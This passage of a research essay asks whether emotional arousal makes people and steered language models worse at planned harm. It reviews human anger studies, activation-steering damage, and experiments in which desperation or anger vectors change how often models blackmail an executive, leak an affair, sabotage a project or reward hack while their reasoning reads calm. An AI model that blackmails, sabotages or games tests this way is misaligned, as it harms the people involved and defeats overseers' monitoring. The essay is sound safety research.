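which works out to g ≈ 0.304 × (a + b). In the first round, angry players missed this number by 27.5 on average and the control group by 22.3. Anger also increased the share of players who seemed to choose without considering the others at all, by nine percentage points. Over all ten rounds it cost a player about £0.65 per round. Since the three players in a group shared a £10 prize each round, average earnings were £3.33, so anger cost a player about a fifth of that.

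A second experiment replaced anger with sadness, which is just as unpleasant but lower in arousal, and found no significant effect. This is only weak evidence that arousal explains the harm from anger, because players lost an estimated £0.53 per round when sad, almost as much as when angry. The two emotions differed more in how far players strayed from the best number, but that difference is only about 1.9 times its standard error, which is borderline.

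The anger in this experiment was mild. The angry group's self-ratings rose by only about 0.3 points more than the control group's on a five-point scale, although the students gave the second rating after the game, when some of the anger may have faded. Intense anger might impair reasoning much more, but an ethics committee is unlikely to approve a study that enrages people and then has them compete for a prize in the same room as an enemy.

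Whether anger helps or hurts also depends on the contest. Castagnetti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gneezy and Imas (2014) in which angry people did better at one task and worse at another. Participants who could anger their opponents did so in the contest where anger would make the opponent play worse, but not in the other. Anger also makes a threat easier to believe, so people who reason worse when angry may still get more of what they demand.

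Other abilities that matter for a long scheme seem to hold up under stress. In *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024) pooled the studies of whether stress makes people more likely to choose a small sum now over a larger one later, and found no effect. In an experiment by Cettolin and colleagues, cited by Veszteg and colleagues, stress did not reduce preference coherence, the consistency of people's choices with one another. However, stress has sometimes worsened performance in games of strategy.

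### Whether agitation makes people more willing to do harm

Folk wisdom has it that stress and anger bring out the worst in people. For stress, the evidence is surprisingly weak.

The students in Tokyo had several chances to behave badly. In one game they could destroy up to ¥1,000 of a stranger's earnings, at no cost and for no gain. Stressed students destroyed ¥304 on average and calm ones ¥289. When dividing ¥1,000 between themselves and a partner, stressed students kept ¥792 and calm ones ¥740. Neither difference was significant. The largest gap appeared when they could either keep ¥250 or give it up so that a partner would receive double. Only 12% of stressed students gave it up, compared with 23% of calm ones. That result just missed significance, but the experiment had eight outcomes, and one near miss among eight is about what we would expect by chance.

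Other studies had mixed results. Bendahan and colleagues, whom Veszteg and colleagues cite, found that stressed people cared less about what others earned. Two further studies found that stress made women more accepting of unfair offers or more willing to share. These experiments do not show that stress alone reliably makes people more willing to harm others, at least when the harm is the loss of a small sum of money.

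Stress may still change which harmful acts look attractive. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* summarizes a meta-analysis of decisions under uncertainty, which found that stress had significant effects only where seeking rewards and taking risks was a bad idea. Committing a crime that is unlikely to succeed is a decision of this kind, so stressed people might attempt more such crimes.

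Stress might also have the opposite effect. In-Mind's *How stress influences our morality* describes a theory that careful reasoning helps people justify harming someone for the sake of a greater good. If stress interferes with that reasoning, people should fall back on simple rules, such as the rule against killing, and be *less* willing to do harm that needs a clever justification. This prediction matters here because a model that sabotages a project may have objected to it first, as Gemini did before it planted the file of zeros.

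Anger is a better candidate for raising intent. According to the frustration-aggression hypothesis, proposed in 1939, anger leads to hostility toward others whether or not they caused it. Castagnetti and colleagues mention research on the beauty contest game in which some players who kept losing began choosing the worst possible number, apparently out of frustration. A high number cannot win, but it raises the average and upsets the other players' calculations.

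Someone scoring that game for strategic skill would record a beginner's mistake, but the player may have understood the game and stopped trying to win. The company-wide email in the blackmail experiment is ambiguous in the same way. Castagnetti and colleagues can reasonably defend their own result, because their players were angry about events in their own lives, not at one another. But outside the laboratory, people are usually angry at someone and may care more about hurting that person than about winning.

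### Reactive and planned harm

Psychologists who study violence distinguish between reactive and planned acts. Reactive violence is an immediate response to a threat or an insult. Planned violence serves a goal the offender already had, such as getting money or silencing a witness. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since someone can leave a quarrel in a rage and come back an hour later with a weapon, but it separates two different effects of arousal.

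A reactive assault takes few steps and needs no secrecy. The attacker has to attend to one person in front of them, and on Easterbrook's theory a narrowed focus should help with that. The attacker's loss of working memory does almost nothing to protect the victim. Arousal is more of a handicap for planned harm such as blackmail, where losing working memory would ruin the scheme because the offender has to keep track of alibis, witnesses and timing.

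It is hard to measure how much more often aroused offenders fail in practice, because the offenders researchers can interview are mostly those the police have caught. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can bias the results. Suppose that 100 calm people and 100 enraged people each commit a crime, and that 80 of the calm people and 40 of the enraged people plan it well. If the police catch 20% of the good planners and 80% of the bad ones, they will catch 32 calm offenders, of whom 16 (50%) planned well, and 56 enraged offenders, of whom 8 (14%) did.

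A researcher who visits the prison will find that 64% of the inmates acted in a rage and that only half of the calm ones had planned well. Neither figure holds for the offenders as a whole. Half of them were calm, and 80% of the calm ones had planned well. Prisoners' own accounts distort the picture further, because many legal systems punish a killing in sudden anger less severely than a premeditated one, which gives defendants a good reason to say they were furious.

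Getting caught is also a poor measure of whether an offender succeeded in doing harm. A murderer who leaves fingerprints has still killed someone. Arrest comes closer to failure in blackmail or fraud, where the offender needs to get away with it to profit.

"Desperate" can describe a person's situation as well as their emotional state, and the two affect competence differently. Suppose a tenant has $400 and needs $1,000 by Friday to avoid eviction. Stealing would give the tenant a 40% chance of getting $1,000 and a 60% chance of arrest. If the tenant considers arrest no worse than losing their home, theft is the better bet, because without it eviction is certain. A neighbour with $1,100 who faces the same odds can keep their home without stealing, so they have good reason to stay honest.

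The $1,000 line acts as a desperation threshold. Falling below it makes a risky crime look sensible to the tenant, even without panic or confusion. The tenant can still work out the odds calmly. In that case, the tenant is much more willing to commit the crime and just as able to carry it out, so desperation would not make the attempt more likely to fail.

The blackmail test puts a model in much the same position. A model that behaves as though it prefers to stay in service has nothing to lose by taking a risk, whatever its activations look like. If it blackmails more often in a "desperate" scenario, researchers therefore can't assume that a desperate internal state caused the increase, or that the model's planning has suffered.

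Offenders also have time to calm down during a long crime. Castagnetti and colleagues note evidence that an emotional state may last only a few minutes, whereas embezzlement can go on for years and a poisoner may prepare for weeks. The resentment behind such a crime may flare up repeatedly, but in between the offender has quiet hours in which to reread the forged invoices and fix what looks suspicious. A person can therefore conceive a plan in anger and carry it out calmly. If a researcher adds a steering vector at every token, the model has no such chance to recover, so human offenders may be a poor guide to how a continuously steered model will perform.

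## What induced emotion and strong steering do to a model's competence

Strong enough steering ruins a model's output regardless of what the vector represents. If researchers steer a model toward rage and it fails at its task, the rage may have impaired its planning, as it might a person's, or the steering may have disrupted the model's computation regardless of the emotion. The difference matters because a hostile prompt can also put a model into an angry state, without anyone adding a vector to its activations.

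### How steering damages a model

A model's activation can be a list of 4,096 numbers. Such a list can take an enormous range of values, but ordinary text tends to produce activations on or near a much thinner curved surface, called a manifold. Training adjusts the later layers to process activations near this surface, but does little to determine how those layers respond to activations far from it.

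Steering moves the activations in a straight line, which sooner or later leaves a curved surface. Suppose that the added vector is s times as long as the activations and at right angles to them, as two unrelated directions in such a large space nearly always are. By Pythagoras' theorem,

new length = old length × √(1 + s²)

and the activations turn through an angle of arctan(s). At a steering strength of 0.1 they turn by about 6 degrees and get half a percent longer. At a strength of 1 they turn by 45 degrees and get 41% longer. Most current models rescale activations to a standard length before a layer reads them. After a push of strength 1, this rescaling shrinks the information that came from the text to 71% of its normal size, and the layer reads it mixed with an equally large signal that the text did not produce.

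The later layers then process the mixture incorrectly. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this mathematically, with activations becoming steadily less usable as they move away from the manifold. The steady decline is an assumption, but it fits experimental results. With the insecure-code vector that Cao and colleagues used, all the answers were coherent at a steering strength of 1, a fifth were coherent at 3, and almost none were at 5.

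Finally, errors can compound because each odd word becomes part of the input for every word that follows. Suppose steering gives each token a 0.1% chance of permanently derailing the text. A reply of 100 tokens then has about a 90% chance of staying intact, one of 1,000 tokens has about a 37% chance, and one of 3,000 has about a 5% chance. The same steering could therefore leave a short threatening email intact but derail a long negotiation. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes how activations can drift further from their natural length or direction as the intervention accumulates across tokens, and how the text becomes repetitive and less fluent.

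Long texts can go wrong without any steering, though. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) had models write long stories passage by passage, with an intensity that followed a planned course on the Beaufort wind scale. An automated judge flagged passages that drifted away from the story, became incoherent or slipped into the manner of a chat assistant. These made up 50% of passages with no steering, 44% when a prompt asked for the intensity, and 65% under constant steering. Some of the damage came from the earlier text. When the story so far contained bad passages, detecting a bad continuation and generating another one improved the results, but constant steering did not.

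### Damage depends on the direction

Steering a model toward anger can damage its coherence much more than steering it equally hard toward joy. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) trained classifiers to tell emotions apart from the activations of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They used the directions that separated the emotions as steering vectors, which they added at three of the model's 80 layers while it followed the instruction "Write one sentence." Three people rated 80 sentences from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition each came from. Coherence averaged 8.45 for steering toward joy and 2.43 for steering toward anger. Only about half the words in the angry sentences were recognizable English, and roughly 40% of those were swear words.

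Choi and Weber generated half of the sentences by steering the model straight along the line between joy and anger. With equally strong steering in each direction, coherence was 8.68 toward joy and 2.47 toward anger. They suggest that steering toward anger takes the model off the manifold, or that the training that makes a chat model polite has weakened its representations of negative emotion. A chat model's normal state is also probably closer to joy than to anger, so the same step toward anger would take it further from the states it usually occupies. For the other half, they tried to stay on the manifold by steering through a neutral state. This raised the share of real words in the angry sentences from 46% to 53%, but the raters found them no more coherent.

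The experiment can't show that arousal did the damage, because joy and anger differ mainly in valence and both can be intense. It also used only one steering strength. The failure doesn't look much like human anger either, since an enraged person may forget who is on the recipient list but still writes in words. A model that has lost much of its ability to write English would fail at any writing task, so its failure is weak evidence of how rage affects strategy.

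Distance from a model's usual behaviour seems a better guide to the damage from steering than the unpleasantness of the persona. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two small models toward and away from six personas, including an evil one, a humorous one and a chronically helpless "loser". For all six, coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when they amplified the persona than when they pushed the model back toward neutral behaviour. This happened with humour as well as with evil, so unpleasantness may not be the cause.

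Steering can greatly reduce coherence and relevance, even for ordinary traits. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, from writing in capitals to deceiving people, and compared the results with prompting for each behaviour. On a 100-point scale, coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 under steering, about half its level under prompting. These averages cover all the trials, and coherence fell steadily as the steering got stronger, so a well-chosen strength would presumably do better.

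Bas and Novak's other finding gives more support to the hope that competence fails first, because steering induced misaligned inclinations better than it induced factual knowledge. For misaligned behaviours such as deception and power-seeking, steering scored 71.3 and prompting 69.4. When the model had to play a public figure such as Marie Curie, which takes factual knowledge, steering scored only 51.4 and prompting 89.1. However, imitating Marie Curie is a very different task from planning blackmail, and an automated judge can give a high deceptiveness score to an answer that would deceive nobody.

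Steering does not degrade all of a model's abilities at once. Izawa and colleagues also gave their steered models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For every persona except the one that makes things up, scores changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths that made the models' free text incoherent. A model in this condition can't write a persuasive threat, but it might still choose the right file to delete. Judging a steered agent by the coherence of its text may therefore underestimate the harm it can do when its actions are short commands.

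### Steering with less damage

Some of this damage comes from the steering method itself, because the residual stream carries all the information the model is using, and a vector added there can disturb much more than the intended trait. Izawa and colleagues looked for a narrower target among the attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between positions in the text. In each of their two main models, three heads in one layer were mostly responsible for producing a persona, and steering only those heads did much less damage.

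To compare methods fairly, they calculated the average trait score each could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or higher. For the humorous persona in Qwen2.5-7B, steering the residual stream in the usual place reached 17.8 out of 100, while steering the three heads reached 60.7. The persona most relevant to arousal is "passionate", which they define as high-energy drive. Steering within the attention layer brought it to about 95 in both models at the same coherence threshold. This shows that a model can sound highly energetic and still write coherently, though chat models may be enthusiastic even without steering.

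Steering the attention heads worked best in 20 of 24 comparisons. The exceptions included attempts to amplify harmful or dishonest personas in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering the residual stream just after the attention step worked better. Izawa and colleagues infer that harmful behaviour involves more of the model than style does. If so, researchers may find it harder to keep a model coherent when making it malicious than when making it funny.

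Another way to limit the damage is to steer only when the model needs it. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave models malicious instructions to lie or to be dismissive, then steered them back toward honesty or compassion. At each token they measured how far the activations pointed in the honest direction, a number we can call ρ, and compared it with a threshold m. If ρ was above m, they left the activations alone. If it was below, one of their methods applied

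h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

where v is the honest direction, scaled to a length of 1. With α = 1 this reflects the activations to the other side of the threshold, so a token that is only slightly dishonest gets only a slight push.

All the methods restored honesty to a similar degree, but constant steering lowered scores on three tests of general ability and made the models repeat themselves most in long conversations. Over ten turns of emotional support, coherence declined under constant steering but held up under the selective methods. Herbster and colleagues chose settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence, so the good coherence scores partly reflect that choice. They also steered models toward behaviour that training had already encouraged, which should be easier than steering them toward rage.

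The honesty vector also affected play in a game where two impostors have to deceive the rest of the crew. When Herbster and colleagues steered the impostors, the impostors' win rate fell from 51% to 5% with one selective method and to 20% with the reflection method. Nothing suggests that the steering confused them. They lost because impostors need to lie to win and steering had made them more honest, so a plan can fail without any general loss of competence.

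A third remedy is to shrink the steered activations back to their original length while keeping their new direction. *A Coin Flip Per Token* found that this kind of safeguard improved fluency without weakening the steering. All three remedies imply that an experiment using constant steering of the residual stream will probably exaggerate how much an emotional state reduces competence.

### Models that recover in mid-answer

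The calculation about derailment assumed that a model never gets back on track. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that some models recover. They steered models away from their assigned task. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject while the steering was still on. Smaller models did this less often. Controls showed that the model's tendency to follow the on-topic words it had most recently written explained only part of the recovery.

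Even a small chance of recovery makes a big difference in a long text. Suppose again that each token has a 0.1% chance of derailing the model, but that a derailed model has a 0.4% chance per token of recovering. The share of tokens written in a derailed state then settles at 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.004), or 20%. Without recovery, it would keep climbing toward 100%.

McKenzie and colleagues raised the 3.8% figure by prompting models to monitor themselves and by fine-tuning them on examples of self-correction. Models that learn to check their own reasoning might also correct themselves more often. But desperation may be harder for a model to notice in its own text than a change of subject, since an email that threatens an executive is still on topic. A model could therefore recover from the incoherence a perturbation causes but remain hostile.

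### Moderate arousal can improve performance

*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models follow the upside-down U. Sun, Li and colleagues are a different group from the Sun and colleagues who mapped valence and arousal. Their method, E-STEER, controls valence, arousal and dominance, the sense of being in control. Dominance separates anger from fear, since psychologists usually place anger high on it and fear low.

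E-STEER uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at any moment. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B the same task with different emotional labels and selected the features that responded most consistently. They then built steering vectors from these and scaled them to the length of the activations at the model's 17th layer. Each dimension runs from −10 to +10, with 0 as neutral.

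The model was tested as an agent with three parts: one that plans, one that judges plans and answers, and one that carries out the steps. The tasks were multi-step questions, many of which require searching for information. For each dimension, the success rate was highest at intermediate levels and lower toward either extreme.

| Dimension | Best level | Success at the best level, compared with neutral | Spread between best and worst levels, relative to the average | Success at the worst level, as a share of neutral |
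|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | +3 | 16.7% higher | 57.6% | 49% to 74% |
| Valence | −3 | 16.0% higher | 145.2% | At most 47% |
| Dominance | +3 | 28.0% higher | 145.5% | At most 52% |

The last column is our own calculation. The average success rate has to lie between the worst and the best. If f is the spread, this means that

best × (1 − f) ≤ worst ≤ best / (1 + f)

When f is greater than 1, the lower limit is negative and tells us nothing.

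At the worst level of arousal, then, the agent still succeeded at least about half as often as in its neutral state. By the rule for strategic success, doubling misaligned intent would roughly cancel that loss, and raising it by about a third might be enough. Arousal, the dimension that inspired the comparison with people, had a smaller effect than valence or dominance.

Performance is best at mild unpleasantness, moderate arousal and fairly high dominance, a combination psychologists would place close to irritation. Sun, Li and colleagues report the three dimensions separately, so we don't know whether the gains would add up in an irritated agent. But their results don't suggest that mild anger makes an agent perform worse.

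The three parts of the agent responded differently. Under moderate arousal, the agent revised its plans 46% less often than in the neutral state. The part that carried out the steps changed least, perhaps because tool calls allow little variation for mood to affect. The pattern resembles how people fall back on routine under stress, and it would favour a harmful plan that the agent had already worked out.

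On a logic test, Sun, Li and colleagues replaced the emotion features with random ones, and performance varied 70.9% less across the levels. For valence, the variation fell from 34.1% to 3.4%. This is good evidence that the emotion features themselves mattered on that test. But they did not repeat this control on the agent tasks, so the agent results, including the 16.7%, could partly reflect more general effects of steering.

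The gain also compares the best of several levels with a single neutral one, so chance alone could produce some of it. If true success were 40% at every level and each level were tested on 100 tasks, the best of six non-neutral levels would score about 6 points too high on average, a relative gain of about 15%. Using the same tasks at every level reduces this effect. The patterns on simpler tasks recurred with random sampling and in a second model, gpt-oss-20b, so they are unlikely to be pure chance, but the exact size of the agent's gain deserves little weight.

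### Stressful prompts and scarce food

Researchers looked for the curve in language models before they had good ways to steer emotion. In *StressPrompt*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 instructions meant to convey different amounts of stress and had 20 people rate them from 1 to 10. The team then placed the instructions before standard test questions and concluded that models do best under moderate stress.

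The reported scores support the rise better than the fall. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 27.5% on MMLU at stress level 1, 56.0% at level 5 and 53.0% at level 10. The scores at level 10 varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, so the three-point drop is weak evidence of a decline. The level 1 score is also strange, since it is close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, and the model reached only 35.1% with an ordinary instruction to be helpful. It may have known the answers but failed to give them in the expected form. Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, stayed between 69.8% and 70.1% at every level.

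We also can't infer how aroused the model is from a person's rating of a prompt. Shen and colleagues found that activations in deeper layers distinguished stressful prompts from relaxed ones, but the earlier experiment with negative phrases showed that a prompt people find stressful need not raise the model's arousal.

The experiment in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) was even further removed from the model's internal state. Sixteen agents, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were placed on a grid where they could gather food, trade, attack one another or move. Each agent used up a fixed amount of food every turn and died when it had none left. Pasichnyk raised this amount and counted trades. The agents made 11 and 12 trades in two runs when the amount was 2, 29 when it was 5, and 8 when it was 7, which looks like the upside-down U.

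The experiment varied how scarce food was and did not measure or change the model's activations. Scarcity changes what it makes sense for an agent to do, as the threat of eviction did for the tenant, even if the agent's "arousal" stays the same. Scarcity also kills the traders, and the game lasted only 20 turns at the highest cost, compared with 60 at the two lower ones. Agents made about 0.2 trades per turn at a cost of 2, 0.48 at a cost of 5 and 0.4 at a cost of 7, so those under the most pressure traded about twice as often as those under the least.

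Most settings had only one run, so the peak at 29 could be luck. Even if it recurs, we would learn how much scarcity is best for trade, but not whether an agitated model thinks less clearly.

### Emotion and the quality of choices

A person in a strong emotional state can go wrong by making inconsistent choices, or by making consistent choices that serve different preferences. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) looked for both in Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

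The researchers measured consistency against four axioms of rational choice. Completeness requires that the model can rank any two options, and transitivity rules out circular preferences. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third possibility into both options leaves the preference between them unchanged. The researchers induced emotions either with prompts or by adding vectors to the activations. Both methods modestly lowered compliance with the axioms, and stronger emotion lowered it more.

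The changes in preference were often much larger. With no emotion induced, the model chose between a sure payment and a gamble almost entirely by expected value. A prompt that induced fear made it refuse nearly every gamble, and one that induced anger made it accept gambles worth less than the sure payment. Adding fear or anger vectors to the activations shifted its choices in the same directions, but more gradually and less reliably, and it was still more likely to accept better gambles.

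Tak and colleagues describe the effect of fear partly through a utility function u(x) = x^ρ, where ρ is about 1 for the neutral model and lower for the frightened one. Take a choice between a sure $5 and a 10% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $10 on average, so the neutral model takes it. If the model judges the odds correctly, it prefers the gamble only when

0.1 × 100^ρ > 5^ρ

which requires ρ to be above about 0.77. A frightened model with ρ = 0.5 takes the $5, and there is nothing inconsistent about that. It is competently pursuing a different goal. An angry model that accepts bad gambles could likewise plan a risky crime in a perfectly orderly way. More of its attempts would fail, but because it had accepted worse odds.

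Prompting a model to show an emotion also seems to work differently from adding the emotion to its activations. In an example from Tak and colleagues, a prompted model works out that it should gamble, then decides not to because the user wants it to show fear. A model with fear added to its activations writes frightened reasoning instead. Prompting is closer to acting, and it leaves the model's calm calculation intact. A hostile prompt that gets a model to play an enraged character might therefore reduce its skill very little.

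Small biases can add up over a long task. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, had agents play the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run because of penalties, while the other two pay $50 a draw and make money overall. Before the game, the model described an imagined scene that would make someone angry, sad, anxious or happy, and this description stayed in its context.

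On average, emotion did not significantly change how well the agents learned to pick the good decks. Anger had effects in particular cases, but they were inconsistent. It made a simple agent built on Qwen2.5-7B settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier, and made the same kind of agent built on gpt-oss-20b settle later. Neither change reliably affected the quality of later choices. In a more elaborate agent built on gpt-oss-20b, anger made the model stick with a bad start, which is a loss of competence.

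The overall result is weaker than it sounds. Ho and colleagues ran 18 games in each condition, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect only when the effect is nearly one standard deviation. The effects of stress on people in the earlier meta-analysis were around 0.3 standard deviations, which this experiment would usually miss. The effect of imagining one scene may also be too mild to last through 100 rounds of wins and losses.

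### Whether the human mechanism carries over

These experiments borrow their predictions from psychology, but the psychological explanation may not apply to models. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that an emotion interprets a situation, for example as a threat, and reorganizes how the mind works in response. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while and then fade. They accept that Anthropic's Claude shows something like the interpretation. They find no evidence of the reorganization, since the model runs the same fixed computation for every token and its emotion vectors only change its output.

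If they are right, we have no reason to expect a desperate model to lose track of who is on the recipient list. A model whose attention does not narrow would change only in its inclination, and would still use all the cues that, on Easterbrook's theory, an enraged person misses.

The point about fixed computation is correct for a single token but less convincing for a whole answer, because a model that reasons in writing can stop early or go on for pages. Sun, Li and colleagues found that excessive arousal or dominance tended to make Qwen3-8B end its reasoning prematurely, and anger made one of Ho and colleagues' agents commit to a deck sooner. Both look like faster decisions. What the attention heads copy from the earlier text is not fixed either, because it depends on the activations, which steering changes. These experiments did not test whether an emotion vector narrows what the heads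 copy.

Goldenberg and Gross say they would change their minds if emotion-like states produced sustained changes in a model's attention, speed and responses. Easterbrook's theory suggests a test. Researchers could give a steered agent a task with one central fact and several peripheral ones, such as who else can read a message, and record which facts it uses as the steering gets stronger. If emotion narrows attention, the agent should stop using the peripheral facts first. If researchers steer it with a matched random vector instead, it should stop using those facts no faster than general damage would explain.

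A model might also make mistakes when angry, as people do, without sharing the mechanism that causes them in people. It has learned from many stories and reports in which furious people make foolish mistakes, so when it writes a furious character, it may reproduce the mistakes along with the fury. The incompetence would then depend on how those texts portray furious people, and a different character, such as a cold and patient avenger, could be just as hostile without making those mistakes.

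Steering also does damage by pushing activations far from those that ordinary text produces. This kind of damage is the best documented of the three and the easiest to avoid. If a model becomes desperate from reading emails, its activations come from text, so they probably lie much closer to the normal range than those of a model with a large vector added. Such a model could have the inclination that a desperation vector produces with very little of the damage.

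## Emotion steering and misaligned choices

Anthropic published the best-known experiment on emotion and misconduct in April 2026. As Williams (2026) explains in *Do bots feel bad?*, Sofroniew and colleagues assembled a set of short stories for each of 171 emotions, in which a character feels that emotion, and recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as it processed them. To get a vector for each emotion, they took the average activations for its stories and subtracted the average for all the other emotions' stories. The main axis of difference among the 171 vectors correlated closely (0.81) with people's ratings of valence, and the next axis correlated only modestly with arousal.

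The researchers then added some of these vectors while the model took the blackmail test. The model was an early snapshot that Anthropic never released. According to The Decoder, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs without steering. Steering toward desperation raised the rate, and steering toward calm lowered it. Goldenberg and Gross report that steering the model toward desperation and away from calm raised the rate to 72%, while doing the reverse lowered it to 0%.

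Intent therefore more than tripled. By the rule for strategic success, the desperate model would succeed less often than the unsteered one only if its competence fell below 31% of its normal level. The blackmail rate includes all threats, whether or not they would work, and some of what the model wrote was wild. With calm reduced, it wrote "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL," although the capital letters don't make the threat less believable.

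The 22% and 72% figures both come from an unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5. The released version rarely blackmails anyone in this test.

### What strong anger did

Steering the model moderately toward anger also raised the blackmail rate, but steering it strongly led it to reveal the affair to the entire company. This is the clearest known case of a perturbed model that could still write and address an email but could no longer follow a coherent strategy.

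Whether the rate of misconduct fell depends on how the grader defines misconduct. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models that earn rewards for misbehaving during training, prints the instructions for its automated blackmail judge. The instructions require a conditional threat made directly to the victim and exclude responses that only pass the information to other people. Under those instructions, the company-wide email is not blackmail, so the anger curve would rise and then fall, and a reader might conclude that strong anger makes the model safe. A grader that searched for words like "affair" and "expose" would count the email, and the curve would stay high.

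A harmless task that depends on keeping a secret would help show whether anger had damaged the model's planning or only shifted its goal to revenge. For example, the same model, with the same anger vector, could be asked to sell a used car and told that the owner would accept $6,000. If it reveals that figure to the buyer, anger has impaired its ability to withhold information. If it keeps the figure secret and bargains well, it probably still had that ability when it exposed the affair but was no longer pursuing a bargain.

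Arousal alone is a poor guide to which emotional states will spoil a plan. Desperation and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, but the reported failure came from anger. A desperate character wants a way out, which blackmail offers, while an angry character wants to hurt someone, and exposing the secret does that immediately.

### Harmful choices without visible distress

Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. After several failures, it wrote a shortcut that used a mathematical property shared by all the test cases, which passed the tests without solving the general problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task. Steering toward desperation made reward hacking more common,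 and steering toward calm made it less common.

Reward hacking provides better evidence about competence than blackmail does, because the tests check the result. A model needs some skill to pass them by cheating, since it has to find a weakness in the tests and write working code to exploit it.

The Decoder reports that when researchers added more desperation, the model's reasoning sometimes read as methodical and calm while it cheated. When they reduced calm instead, the model also cheated more, but it wrote things like "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" Someone watching the output for signs of agitation would miss the cheating that came with calm reasoning.

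Experiments with pain support the same conclusion. *The Pain Axis* (2026) steered models along a direction that separates descriptions of pain from other text, and they began to choose harmful options over harmless ones, whether the harm was to users, other models or themselves. The 32-billion-parameter model could still recall facts, so steering had not caused a general collapse in its abilities, although recalling facts is not the same as planning.

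Arousal doesn't explain these choices either. Steering toward sadness, which is low in arousal, produced a weaker version of the pattern that pain produced. Steering toward fear, which is high in arousal, led to harmful choices in 3% to 16% of trials. Random vectors of the same length did so in 8% to 19%, so fear added nothing beyond the effect of perturbing the model by that amount.

The same paper also tested the model without steering, using 140 saved conversations in which a user insults, dismisses or gaslights it. These conversations activated the pain direction, but in 560 first choices the model never pressed a button that only did harm. It might still accept a less extreme option, but the result is a reason not to assume that a hostile user can produce every effect that a steering vector can.

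Asking a model how it is doing would not help much in identifying the state driving its behavior. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), pain steering made some models more likely to press a button that promised relief at the user's expense. Afterwards, they named pain in 5.8% of their reports, compared with 15.2% when the researchers gave them the same transcripts without the steering vector.

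### Blackmail and coherence in Gemma 3 12B

A small independent experiment on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, measured both blackmail and textual coherence. The experimenter wrote 20 pairs of sentences, each describing one situation in a desperate version and a calm version, and subtracted the calm activations from the desperate ones. During the blackmail test, the experimenter added the resulting vector at layer 16 of 48. Each condition had 15 to 20 runs with the same prompt.

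The last column of the table applies the bounds on joint rates to the two measured columns.

| Steering | Blackmail | Coherent output | Coherent blackmail, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, strength 2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Calm, strength 1 | 13% | 100% | 13% |
| None | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Desperate, strength 1 | 80% | 80% | 60% to 80% |
| Desperate, strength 2 | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Four random vectors, strength 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

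Mild steering toward calm cut the blackmail rate from 67% to 13% and left every output coherent. The percentages are all consistent with 15 runs per condition, which would give 95% Wilson intervals of 42% to 85% without steering and 4% to 38% with mild calm steering. These intervals don't overlap, so the effect is clear despite the small number of runs.

The effect of steering toward desperation is unclear. At strength 1, between 60% and 80% of all runs were coherent blackmail, compared with 67% for the unsteered model, so the change could be anywhere from a 7-point fall to a 13-point rise. Among coherent runs, the share was between 75% and 100%, which weakly suggests that intent rose. But 12 blackmails in 15 steered runs is not reliably different from 10 in 15 unsteered runs.

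At strength 2, the model steered toward desperation stopped blackmailing because only about one run in 15 was still coherent. Random vectors at this strength left no coherent output at all, so steering this strong makes Gemma 3 12B incoherent in most directions. The collapse is therefore not evidence that desperation in particular impairs planning. The blackmail rate alone could suggest that it does, because the rate rises to 80% and then falls to zero, as we would expect if extreme desperation made a model too incompetent to do harm.

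Calm is the exception. Under steering of the same size, 73% of outputs stayed readable, perhaps because calm, like joy, is close to a chat model's usual state. The experimenter didn't test random vectors at strength 1, where the most useful results are, or any strengths between 1 and 2, where the outputs of the model steered toward desperation went from mostly readable to mostly gibberish.

The experimenter also looked for when Gemma 3 12B decides whether to blackmail, and it apparently does so during its reasoning. A classifier trained on activations could not distinguish runs that ended in blackmail from honest runs at the point when the model first noticed its leverage. By the end of the model's reasoning, the classifier ranked a blackmail run above an honest one about 74% of the time.

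Subtracting this "decision" direction hardly changed the model's behaviour. Blackmail stayed between 53% and 60%, within chance of the original 67%. Yet the decision direction and the desperation vector have a cosine of about 0.75, which means that they point in fairly similar directions. That still leaves room for a difference. A vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.75 to another has a part at right angles to it of length

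√(1 − 0.75²) ≈ 0.66

The emotional effect may come from that part, or from the layer and strength, which differed between the two interventions.

### Larger and smaller Gemma models

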